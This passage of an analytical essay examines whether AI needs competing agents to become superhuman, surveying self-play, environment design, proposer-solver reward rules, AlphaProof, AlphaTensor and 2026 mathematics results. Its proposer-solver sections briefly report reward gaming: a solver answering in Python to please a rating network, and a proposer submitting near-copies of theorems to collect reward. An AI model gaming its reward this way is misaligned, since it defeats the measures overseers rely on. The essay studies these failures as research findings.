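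Unsolved problems in science make the same reply more concrete. Nobody has to invent the question of what causes a poorly understood disease, and an answer usually leads to further questions. To show that a fixed dataset has limits, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of a program trained on all human knowledge from before the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow openings and forms a pattern of bands. The program could not have predicted this result. But the example also supports the case for a lone learner, because the program needed an experiment that involves no opponent.

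This reply has a practical weakness, which is that experiments take time. Even a very fast artificial researcher would have to wait for crystals to grow or patients to recover. Two programs can play each other thousands of times while a laboratory prepares one sample. This speed makes self-play helpful wherever a contest teaches the right skill, but a program can also get quick feedback without an opponent by checking its own proofs or running its own code.

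Premise 6 is therefore false in general. It holds for small, simple environments, including many that researchers were building by hand when Leibo et al. described the "problem problem".

### Can anything else supply the problems?

A defender of competition can accept all this and still object that a huge supply of problems is little use to a learner that can't find the right ones. Most statements of arithmetic are either trivial or hopelessly difficult, and most things one could do in a laboratory teach nothing. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue similarly that a reinforcement learner in a small, unchanging world settles into repeating the same actions and stops producing new data. In a large world, it may take almost forever to stumble on a complicated behaviour that earns a reward. Developers can reward it for curiosity, but they still have to decide in which direction it should explore.

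This seems to me the most serious argument for premise 7.

Competition might be necessary if training lacked problems of the right difficulty, rather than problems in general, because an evenly matched opponent supplies suitable problems automatically. But the model that Sun and colleagues trained on robot-sorting puzzles faced the same shortage, and partial credit let it progress without an opponent.

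Other systems have also found suitable problems without rivals, at least for a while. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its training favoured the tasks the agent could learn most from, and over time the agent learned to handle an increasingly wide range of unfamiliar tasks. After about a month of training, the novelty began to level off.

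POET, another of their examples, trains a population of agents, each paired with its own terrain. It creates new terrains by making small random changes to existing ones, and it sometimes moves agents from one terrain to another. Some agents eventually master terrains that they could not have learned by training on them directly, because they first picked up useful skills on other terrains. Nothing in POET earns a reward when an agent fails. POET should also level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its terrain encoding can represent.

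These plateaus show only that two sources of problems that don't involve rivals had limits. Hughes and colleagues trace AdA's plateau to the variety of its tasks and the size of its neural network, and they report that increasing either one let the agent handle more. A competitive game with a small board and a small network would presumably level off for the same reasons. To support premise 7, someone would need to show that rivals kept a learner improving in an environment where every other way of choosing tasks had stopped producing improvement.

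Hughes and his co-authors also suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system, a model that steers the learner towards things people would find new and interesting. Foundation models could fill this role because they have absorbed a good deal of human taste. But an observer with human tastes may pass over problems that people undervalue (see premise 2). This should do less damage than relying on a human rater, because the observer only chooses what to attempt, and a grounded reward can still determine whether the attempt worked.

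Cooperation is another source of new problems, and the evidence comes from Leibo and colleagues, who made the original case for autocurricula. They consider people who share a pasture. Each family gains by grazing one more animal, but overgrazing hurts everyone. One family's restraint achieves almost nothing, so the village needs a rule and a punishment for breaking it. But punishing people is unpleasant, so each family would rather leave it to the others. If the village appoints watchmen, someone has to make sure they do their job. Each solution creates another problem, and the problems grow in scope. In simulations of shared resources that Leibo and colleagues cite, some agents learned to punish those that took too much.

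The families' interests conflict in part, but they all lose if the pasture fails, so this is not a zero-sum game. If such dilemmas can generate a curriculum, then the manifesto supports a social conclusion, that AI needs other agents of some kind. This lies between the experience and competition conclusions. It is also open to the earlier objection that mathematics and the physical world can pose difficult problems without other agents.

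### Does rivalry keep going?

A contest can fail to teach anything new when the players' strategies cycle, which Leibo and colleagues describe as an autocurriculum that endlessly chases its own tail. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the other learns to play paper. The first then learns scissors, the second switches to rock, and the cycle repeats. Both keep adapting, but neither is any better after a thousand changes than after the first three.

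The same game can also stall. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, and a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Then any move earns

(1/3)(+1) + (1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(0) = 0

on average. No move is better than another, so the player has nothing to learn from the results. If both players use this mixture, neither can gain by changing alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The manifesto expects competition to approach such a point in games with few strategies.

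In larger games, training can cycle through the same strategies because of forgetting. A program that trains only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat an older one, so an abandoned strategy becomes effective again. Developers usually deal with this by keeping a large and varied collection of past versions as opponents. This works well in practice, but it means successful self-play already relies on a memory that developers supply and competition does not create.

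Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are more pessimistic about contests between two players. Citing research led by Czarnecki, now at Ineffable Intelligence, they write that as players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the strategies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the players' experience then stops being new. They conclude that "compounding innovation", in which each discovery builds on earlier ones, appears possible only outside such games.

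If the two statements concern different stretches of training, that is compatible with the manifesto's claim that self-play in Go and chess does seem to keep producing innovations. In a game with an enormous number of strategies, a program may far surpass the best people before the useful strategies run short. So premise 8 is plausible for some games if rivalry only has to last long enough for the program to surpass people, and doubtful if it has to last forever. But anyone who defends premise 8 by the weaker standard has to apply that standard to fixed environments too, which makes premise 6 harder to defend.

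Animals are a problem for premise 8 as well. Cheetahs and gazelles have made each other faster, yet their arms race has not led to engineering. Leibo and his co-authors raise this difficulty themselves. They ask whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem and answer "Perhaps not", partly because nothing in the mechanism is special to humans. They suggest that people escaped the cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets one generation keep what an earlier one discovered. Rivalry may have pushed people to invent things, but on this account the inventions accumulated because of memory.

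In their 2024 perspective, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They find that competition for scarce resources, arms races, social relationships, learning by imitation and the formation of larger groups have each brought only partial success in artificial systems, and they think a system combining all of them is more likely to succeed. They may be right, but nobody had built such a system when they wrote, and their proposal makes competition only one helpful component. Researchers would need separate experiments, leaving out one component at a time, to find out whether the combination fails without competition.

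### DeepMind's four routes to superintelligence

More recent work at DeepMind gives competition a fairly modest role. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) considers how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability in all areas, to superintelligence. Its four routes are scaling up models and data, shifts to new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

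*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a longer report, covers the same routes in detail. It defines superintelligence as exceeding the abilities of large organisations of people, and argues that scaling alone might achieve this. Millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running much faster than a person, could amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy was brilliant. That route needs a great deal of computing power, but it doesn't need the copies to compete with one another.

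Competition is most obviously relevant to the route through groups of agents, but even there it is optional. The report describes markets in which agents bid against each other and prices direct their work. It also describes centralised groups, perhaps made up of copies of one agent with a common goal, whose leader could communicate directly with every member. Genewein and colleagues think the useful question is which arrangement suits which situation. They note that groups of people gain mainly from working in parallel and from specialising, but it remains unclear how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from specialising.

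Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) give groups a larger role in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggesting that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model, much as the major transitions in the history of life were social. This is the social conclusion again, and the word "symbiotic" in the title suggests living together more than competing.

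The report lists autocurricula under recursive self-improvement, among weak improvement loops already at work, such as automated tuning and AI-assisted chip design. It puts AlphaZero under the same route, as a system that learns from data it produced earlier. Leibo and Thore Graepel, two of the manifesto's four authors, also worked on the report, so the idea is unlikely to have been overlooked.

Genewein and colleagues stress that all four routes are uncertain, and listing them is not evidence that any of them works. Still, anyone who claims that competition is necessary has to rule out every route that avoids it, and the report describes several that remain open. Genewein and colleagues consider a shortage of reliable feedback one of the most plausible barriers to self-improvement, as systems might produce new designs and ideas faster than anyone can evaluate them. A rival can help with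 that shortage only where beating it is a good measure of the ability one wants.

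## Which training methods count as competition?

Researchers disagree about which training methods are competitive. In proposer-solver training, one role writes tasks and another attempts them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classifies systems with a proposer, a solver and a verifier as cooperative, while Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, call the game between their proposer and solver zero-sum. Much of the recent evidence about language models comes from proposer-solver systems, so how they are classified affects which conclusion that evidence supports.

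A test with three parts gives more consistent answers:

1. Do at least two parties adapt during training?
2. Are their rewards opposed, so that one gains when the other loses?
3. Does one party's behaviour change the task that the other faces?

The first part rules out a program that plays an Atari game against fixed software, and the second rules out teammates. The third rules out cases like two students who sit the same exam for one prize. Their interests conflict, but neither can make the exam harder for the other. This part matters because the case for autocurricula depends on rivals changing each other's problems, which ranking them doesn't do by itself.

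Whether a training method counts as competition depends on how it rewards agents, not on what the developer intends. Training a chess program against itself counts because each copy earns its reward by beating the other, even though the developer wants both to improve.

| Method | How it works | Two adapting parties? | Opposed rewards? | One changes the other's task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum self-play | Copies of a program play a game that only one can win | Yes | Yes | Yes |
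| AlphaStar's league | A program faces a large pool of rivals, some of which specialise in its weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative adversarial networks | One network makes fakes and another tries to spot them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population-based training | Many networks train separately, and the weak ones copy the strong ones | Yes | Only in the ranking | No |
| Group-relative scoring (GRPO) | One model makes several attempts, and training compares each with their average | No | No | No |
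| POET | Random changes produce terrains, and a filter keeps those of suitable difficulty | In part | No | Yes |
| PAIRED | A designer builds mazes that its ally can solve and the learner can't | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposer-solver training | One role writes tasks and the other attempts them | Usually | Depends on the proposer's reward | Yes |

### Contests with and without a ceiling

AlphaStar's league is a more elaborate form of self-play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built it because plain self-play can get stuck in cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. The league has three kinds of agent:

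- Main agents are the ones the developers want to keep. They play past members of the league, and most often those that tend to beat them, as well as current main agents.
- Main exploiters play only the current main agents and learn to exploit their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play past members of the whole league and learn to exploit weaknesses that its members share.

Every agent began by imitating human games. The developers periodically added a frozen copy of each agent to the league and reset the exploiters so that they would find new lines of attack. Twelve agents trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 distinct players.

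Many of a main agent's opponents were therefore frozen copies that no longer learned. The league still passes the first part of the test because new copies kept coming from agents that were still learning, including exploiters that had just adapted to the main agent's latest habits. With only a fixed set of copies, the main agent would have been a lone learner in a varied environment. In a smaller experiment, main agents trained by themselves reached a rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

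Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing realistic images, also pass all three parts. A generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, so each does better when the other does worse. But the generator does best when its fakes are indistinguishable from the real images, so even intense competition only pushes it to match the data.

SPIN, a method for language models that *SPADE* (2026) lists under self-play, is similar. It trains a model to distinguish its own outputs from human demonstrations, which becomes impossible once the two match. These methods are competitive, but they have the same human-data ceiling as imitation.

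### Ranking without rivalry

Population-based training resembles a struggle for survival. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the method, which trains many networks at the same time, each with its own settings, such as how large a change training makes at each step. Now and then, the method compares the networks' scores. It replaces the weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and settings of a network that has fallen behind with those of a better one, then changes the copied settings slightly at random.

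Networks in population-based training don't need to interact. Each would earn the same score on its task if it trained alone, and the method works for ordinary supervised learning, where there is no opponent. A stronger network can cause a weaker one to be overwritten, but it doesn't give the weaker one a new problem to solve. Selection can also favor immediate gains over later ones. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the step size high for much of training and lower it late, whereas population-based training tends to pick whatever scores best now. Developers can run a population on a competitive game, but then the competition comes from the game.

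Group-relative scoring is easier to mistake for a contest, because its numbers resemble a zero-sum game. This is the method described earlier, which compares each attempt with the group's average, and its usual form is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In the earlier example, where two attempts in eight succeeded, the successes score 0.75 each and the failures −0.25 each, so the total is

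2 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) = 0.

A model that works through a fixed list of mathematics problems this way is still doing single-agent grounded training, even though the adjusted scores always total zero and one attempt's success lowers the adjusted score of every other attempt. All eight attempts come from the same model, which learns from every success, and no attempt can hinder another. The original rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, don't depend on the other attempts either. Lu and colleagues describe the average as a baseline for reducing variance. It corrects for how hard the problem is, which makes the updates less noisy.

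### Designers of environments

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that build training environments for other programs. In the main experiment, a designer program places the walls, goal and starting point of a maze, and a learner that sees only part of the maze has to find the goal. Random placement rarely produces anything like a real maze, while a designer rewarded whenever the learner does badly can make the maze impossible to solve by walling off the goal.

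Their method, PAIRED, adds an ally for the designer. Dennis and colleagues call the learner they want to train the protagonist and the ally the antagonist. Training repeats these steps:

1. The designer builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The designer and the antagonist earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This difference is an estimate of regret, the gap between what a learner achieved and what it could have achieved.
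4. The protagonist earns the negative of the same number.

If the goal is walled off, both solvers score zero and the designer gets no reward. To get any, it has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the easiest such maze gives the designer the most reward, because the antagonist finishes it sooner. Once the protagonist has learned the easy mazes, the designer can get reward only from harder ones.

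The opposition is between the protagonist and the designer. The two solvers attempt the maze separately, so they aren't opponents as chess players are. The proof in the PAIRED paper treats the designer and antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) instead describes both solvers as maximising their own scores. The protagonist's incentive is the same under either description, because it can't affect the antagonist's score on a given maze and can reduce the difference between their scores only by doing better itself.

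POET pairs agents with randomly altered terrains, and it has no terrain designer that is rewarded when the agents fail. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A new terrain was eligible only if its agent scored between 50 and 300 on it. A score of 230 marked an efficient crossing, and a fall subtracted 100 points. POET therefore rejected terrains that were far too hard as well as trivial ones.

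Dennis and colleagues describe POET as a population of adversaries that try to minimise the learner's score. This is partly true, because POET admitted the lowest-scoring candidate terrains first when too many passed the filter. But the terrains don't learn, and POET admits a terrain only if its agent already scores at least 50 there, even if no agent can cross it yet. POET adapts this filter from an earlier, stricter method in which a maze can reproduce only if at least one solver gets through it, and a solver can reproduce only if it gets through at least one maze. That makes the relationship between mazes and solvers closer to mutual dependence than to rivalry.

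Wang and colleagues changed the terrain and not just the opponents because, they write, the rest of the environment stays fixed in most systems where agents evolve against each other. They argue that no amount of practice at beating an opponent at Go will produce a system that writes poetry or invents mathematics. If they are right, opponents can't supply every kind of new problem, even where they supply many.

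### Five ways to reward a proposer

In proposer-solver training, the proposer always changes the solver's task, but whether the two compete depends on the proposer's reward. If the solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward on a task equals its solve rate, s. The two are opponents on that task if a small increase in s, with the task held fixed, lowers the proposer's reward.

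Five rules cover most of the designs. In each, r is the proposer's reward:

- Pure opposition: r = −s.
- Difficulty: r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise.
- Middle difficulty: r = s(1 − s).
- Regret: r = s′ − s, where s′ is a stronger solver's solve rate on the same task.
- Gradient alignment: r = cos(g, g*), paid only if 0 < s < 1. Here g is the direction in which learning from the task would move the solver's weights, and g* is the direction that would most improve it on a chosen set of reference problems.

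Suppose a proposer can choose among four tasks. Task A contains a contradiction, so nobody can solve it. The solver succeeds at B, C and D in 10%, 50% and 90% of attempts, and a stronger solver succeeds in 20%, 90% and 100%. D is easy but exercises the skill that the reference problems require, so its alignment score is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C.

| Rule | A (s = 0) | B (s = 0.1) | C (s = 0.5) | D (s = 0.9) | Best-paid task |
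|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure opposition | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | A |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | B |
| Middle difficulty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | C |
| Regret | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | C |
| Gradient alignment | Unpaid | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | D |

Under pure opposition, the proposer's reward can never exceed 0, and an impossible task always gives it that maximum. A hard but solvable task gives less once the solver starts to learn it. Impossible tasks are also easy to write, since leaving out one necessary fact may be enough. But the solver learns nothing from a task it never solves, so the proposer gets its highest reward from tasks that don't train the solver.

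Dennis and colleagues saw this with a simulated hopping robot. They let an adversary push on the robot's joints and gradually raised the adversary's strength over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, an adversary trained only to lower the robot's reward drove that reward to zero and kept it there.

### How developers restrain the opposition

Lu and colleagues keep the opposed rewards but filter out faulty questions. Their proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches the web and writes a question that leads to it. The solver first tries to answer using the proposer's search results, without a search tool. If it fails, the question is discarded. If it succeeds, it tries again using only its own searches, and the proposer earns 1 − s.

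The two rewards now add up to 1 instead of 0, but adding a constant doesn't change which task gives the highest reward. Lu and colleagues say the check adds cooperation to the competition, because both roles have to succeed at it. The check also resembles the rules of chess, which limit the moves players may make but leave them opponents.

The difficulty rule comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes and solves small programming puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. The computer checks the answers by running the programs. The proposer's reward is the same 1 − s that Lu and colleagues use, except that it is 0 when s = 0, which removes the incentive to write impossible tasks. When s is between 0 and 1, the two rewards still add up to 1, so the proposer loses exactly what the solver gains.

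*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that limits the opposition between two sides by giving them something in common. A "challenger" writes instructions and a solver carries them out. In the basic version, the challenger earns the negative of the solver's average reward, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages it from writing meaningless text. Still, Kuba and colleagues report that some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern, the solver answered most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped, because the network that rated its answers gave such replies high scores.

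The original model therefore marks each exchange on a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the instruction is clear and whether the response is useful. Both roles receive these marks on top of their ordinary rewards. The two roles still have opposing incentives over how difficult an instruction should be, but both gain from a clear instruction and a good response, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Language Self-Play is a working example of competition without a grounded reward, because in these experiments the rewards in both versions come from networks' ratings of the text and not from its consequences.

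### Proposers that are closer to teachers

Under the middle-difficulty rule, the proposer and solver have shared interests on hard tasks and opposing interests on easy ones. If the solver's success rate on a task improves from 0.2 to 0.4, the proposer's reward rises from 0.16 to 0.24. If the success rate improves from 0.6 to 0.8, the reward falls from 0.24 to 0.16. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies the formula, s(1 − s), as the product of two things that learning needs, where s is the chance that the learner experiences success and 1 − s is its room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, which, as discussed earlier, determines whether group scoring provides a learning signal.

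Rutherford and colleagues selected environments without a proposer. They generated 5,000 at random, measured the learner's solve rate s on each, and kept the 1,000 with the highest s(1 − s). No other agent has a reward that could oppose the learner's, so the method fails the first part of the test.

They chose this rule partly because regret is hard to compute, since it requires knowing the best possible performance in each environment. They found that common shortcuts for estimating regret tracked the learner's success rate instead, and so favoured tasks it had already mastered. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) explains that high regret can mislead even when the estimate is exact, because the learner may be unable to reduce it. Suppose the goal of a maze is behind one of two identical doors and the learner has time to open only one. The best route through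 that maze always succeeds, but the learner will choose the wrong door half the time however long it trains.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use a simpler rule. Their proposer receives only a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question that the solver answers several times. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree with the majority answer, and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing by making the solver fail more often within that range, so the rewards are not opposed there, although the paper presents the design under the heading "minimax objective". (Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, attribute a sloping, difficulty-based reward to this method, which would make it more competitive than the original paper's formula does.)

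On arithmetic and algebra, the solver is rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer, so a wrong answer gets full reward if the model gives it consistently. On programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction of those tests that its program passes. Majority agreement involves no real opposition and is not a grounded reward. The test-based reward is closer to grounded, but it depends on the proposer's tests being correct.

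A proposer rewarded for gradient alignment comes closest to being a teacher. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to a model's weights alter its error on a problem fastest. If the gradients of two problems point the same way, learning one should also help with the other. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses this cosine as the proposer's reward, so two tasks with the same solve rate can bring very different rewards, depending on whether they teach anything relevant.

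Another system, SOAR, measures the benefit more directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed tasks, tests the copy on reference problems and rewards the proposer based on how much the copy improved. This takes a lot of compute because, unlike comparing gradients, it requires a separate training run for each batch.

A proposer rewarded only for opposing the solver has an incentive to write tasks that nobody can solve, but rewarding it only for being helpful can go wrong too. When CompassPlay applied a helpfulness reward to theorem proving, it showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and gave a higher reward if the new theorem had a similar gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies of the theorem shown, and many had only changed the names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty fixed this.

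Some proposers' rewards barely depend on whether the solver succeeds. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems, such as how to spread a budget over several uses, together with code that solves them. The proposer's reward is the product of three scores: one for a valid problem, one for code that gives the right answer, and one for a structure that is still informative to the solver. The solver's failure doesn't directly increase this reward.

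### One model on both sides

In many of these systems, a single model plays both roles. The model can compete with itself, even though one side wins whatever the other loses, because each role's reward applies only to the actions taken in that role. In Language Self-Play, for example, updates make the model's successful challenges more likely when it acts as the challenger and its successful answers more likely when it acts as the solver. The prompt specifies the role, so the same weights can store both skills, much as one person can learn to play both White and Black.

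Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested whether sharing weights makes a difference in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the reverse. Agents that all shared one set of weights went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, from simple chasing to building shelters and breaking into them. Agents with separate weights went through the same stages but needed more experience to reach them. Sharing weights therefore did not remove the rivalry, at least in this game.

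Whether a proposer and solver compete depends on how the proposer's reward changes with the solver's success, even when the two have separate weights. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, starts both from the same base model and then trains them in turn as two models.

A model trained through "self-play" interacts with itself, but not necessarily as a rival. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces proposer-solver methods back to programs that played zero-sum games against themselves, and the name stayed in use as the rewards changed. In *Self-Harmony* (2025), one model acts as both a solver and a "reframer" that rewords the problem. The two roles work together to find answers that stay the same under both wordings, which the paper calls cooperative self-play.

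### Broad and narrow definitions

Competition could be defined broadly as any training in which one process sets another's tasks or compares several attempts, but this would erase the difference between the two conclusions. Population-based training, POET and GRPO would all count as competition, and so would a lone program that proves theorems and compares its own attempts. The competition conclusion would then be easy to defend, because premise 3 already requires a changing source of tasks.

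A narrow definition might count only strictly zero-sum games. It would exclude the version of Language Self-Play with shared quality marks and most bargaining, where both sides lose if the talks fail. The claim that superhuman AI needs competing agents would then be much bolder and easier to refute. Its defenders could fairly object that the definition leaves out much of the rivalry they had in mind.

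The three-part test falls between these definitions, although its second part allows degrees. Absolute Zero is the hardest to classify. Its proposer and solver have opposed rewards on every task the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it is better described as competition with a rule against impossible tasks than as pure teaching. Rewarding middle difficulty is competitive only when the solve rate is above one half. Self-Questioning Language Models and CompassPlay are not competitive in this sense, even though both have a proposer that adapts to the solver.

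Those who think competition is necessary can therefore cite Absolute Zero as an example, but its success would show at most that this kind of competition is sufficient. To find out whether the opposition itself matters, researchers have to change only the proposer's reward. CompassPlay did this on programming tasks, training the same model in the same way with the difficulty reward in some runs and gradient alignment in others. If a solver learns at least as much from a proposer rewarded for helping it, then it needed well-chosen new tasks rather than a rival.

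## Can AI become superhuman without an opponent?

The claim that superhuman AI needs competing agents would be false if even one system learned to do something better than people without an adapting opponent in its training. Pocket calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, but they aren't evidence about training because they didn't learn arithmetic.

Recent systems in mathematics and programming have beaten the best human results, but we know far more about how some of them learned than about others.

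### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean displays a goal, which is a statement to prove, and the assumptions the prover may use. The prover enters a command called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or displays the goals that remain. Suppose the goal is to show that every natural number is even or odd. The tactic "intro n" picks an arbitrary number n, which leaves the goal of showing that n is even or odd. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

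Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain how this becomes a reinforcement learning problem. Each tactic costs one point, so shorter proofs earn higher totals. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. For example, one tactic might split "P and Q" into its two halves, after which P takes three more tactics and Q takes seven. The total is

−1 − 7 = −8,

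and a shorter proof of P would not improve it.

Training went through these steps:

1. A neural network learned to predict text from a very large collection of computer code and mathematics.
2. It then learned to imitate human provers by predicting the next tactic in proofs from libraries such as Mathlib, a shared collection that Lean's users maintain.
3. People had written too few formal problems for the next stage, so the developers fine-tuned Google's Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary-language problems into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements.
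4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. The network suggested tactics and estimated how much work remained, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero explored the most promising ones. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it.
5. If a hard problem still resisted, a language model wrote variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions. AlphaProof then trained on the variants, sometimes for days, before it solved the original.

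Mistakes in translation did little harm to training. If the translator drops a condition, the problem changes, but AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the new one, and Lean can still check the attempt. The system also prioritized statements that the network had not yet solved or solved only sometimes, which kept much of the practice near the limit of its ability.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, a contest for school students, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took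 up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof was therefore not superhuman in 2024, although people sometimes cite it as if it were. Later provers have done better. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two systems that use Lean each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. A perfect score is still weak evidence of superhuman ability, because the people who set the problems already know how to solve them.

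### Does any part of AlphaProof compete?

AlphaProof's training has no opponent, but several parts of it look like a contest.

Although Chen and Jiang call the reinforcement learning stage "self-play", the network interacts only with Lean, whose rules don't change as the network improves. The attempts to prove and disprove a statement look more like rivals because they can't both succeed, but neither can make the other harder, and the network learns from whichever one works.

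AlphaProof's search resembles play against an opponent in a subtler way. A chess program evaluates each move as if its opponent will make the strongest reply. When AlphaProof splits a goal into parts, its search similarly turns to the part that looks hardest, as though an opponent had chosen it. But a fixed rule makes this choice, and that rule doesn't learn and receives no reward when the prover fails.

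The remaining possible opponent is the language model that writes variants of hard problems. It changes the prover's task, but neither Chen and Jiang nor Google DeepMind describes any reward for stumping the prover. AlphaProof's method is single-agent grounded training, even though its search procedure comes from a program that learned by playing against itself.

### Games for one player

AlphaTensor, another DeepMind system, is a better counterexample because it beat a human record. It looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The textbook method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the textbook 64.

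DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game for one player. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move corresponds to one multiplication and subtracts a simple pattern from the block, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses a point for each move, so the best possible score corresponds to the method with the fewest multiplications. For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, DeepMind's system, AlphaTensor, needed 47 moves, the first improvement on 49 in more than fifty years.

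AlphaDev (2023) applied the same idea to short computer programs. Its player adds one machine instruction at a time and earns reward for a program that sorts numbers correctly and quickly. It found a way to sort three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each learned a task without an opponent and surpassed people at it, so superhuman ability does not always require competition.

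These abilities are narrow, but so is skill at chess. If AlphaTensor is too narrow to count as superhuman AI, then so is AlphaZero, and the record of self-play does not show that competition can produce superhuman AI in the broad sense.

AlphaEvolve is a less clear case. It uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores the results automatically and develops the best ones further. Like the networks in population-based training, the programs compete for survival but cannot affect each other's scores. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial on 67 mathematical problems, in which AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on 36 and slightly improved on it for 23. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who ran the trial, thought an expert could have found any one of the results in a few months.

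AlphaEvolve was therefore superhuman mainly in its range, because few experts could have worked productively on so many subjects. Its search involved no competing agents, but it also depends on a language model that was trained separately, and that training may have involved them.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 language models began to solve problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians. In May, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about distances between points. If someone places n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A line of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives

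n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of every arrangement. OpenAI's model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. That is a small number, but it does not shrink.

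Noga Alon, a leading expert, said he believed every mathematician in the field had thought about this problem. The model solved it with tools from algebraic number theory that specialists already knew but had not expected to matter here. The broad knowledge that a model can acquire from human text may therefore have contributed a lot to the proof, although people who knew both the tools and the problem had not made the connection.

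Further results came quickly:

- In August, OpenAI published ten results on open problems, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which settled a central question in the study of symmetry. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000.
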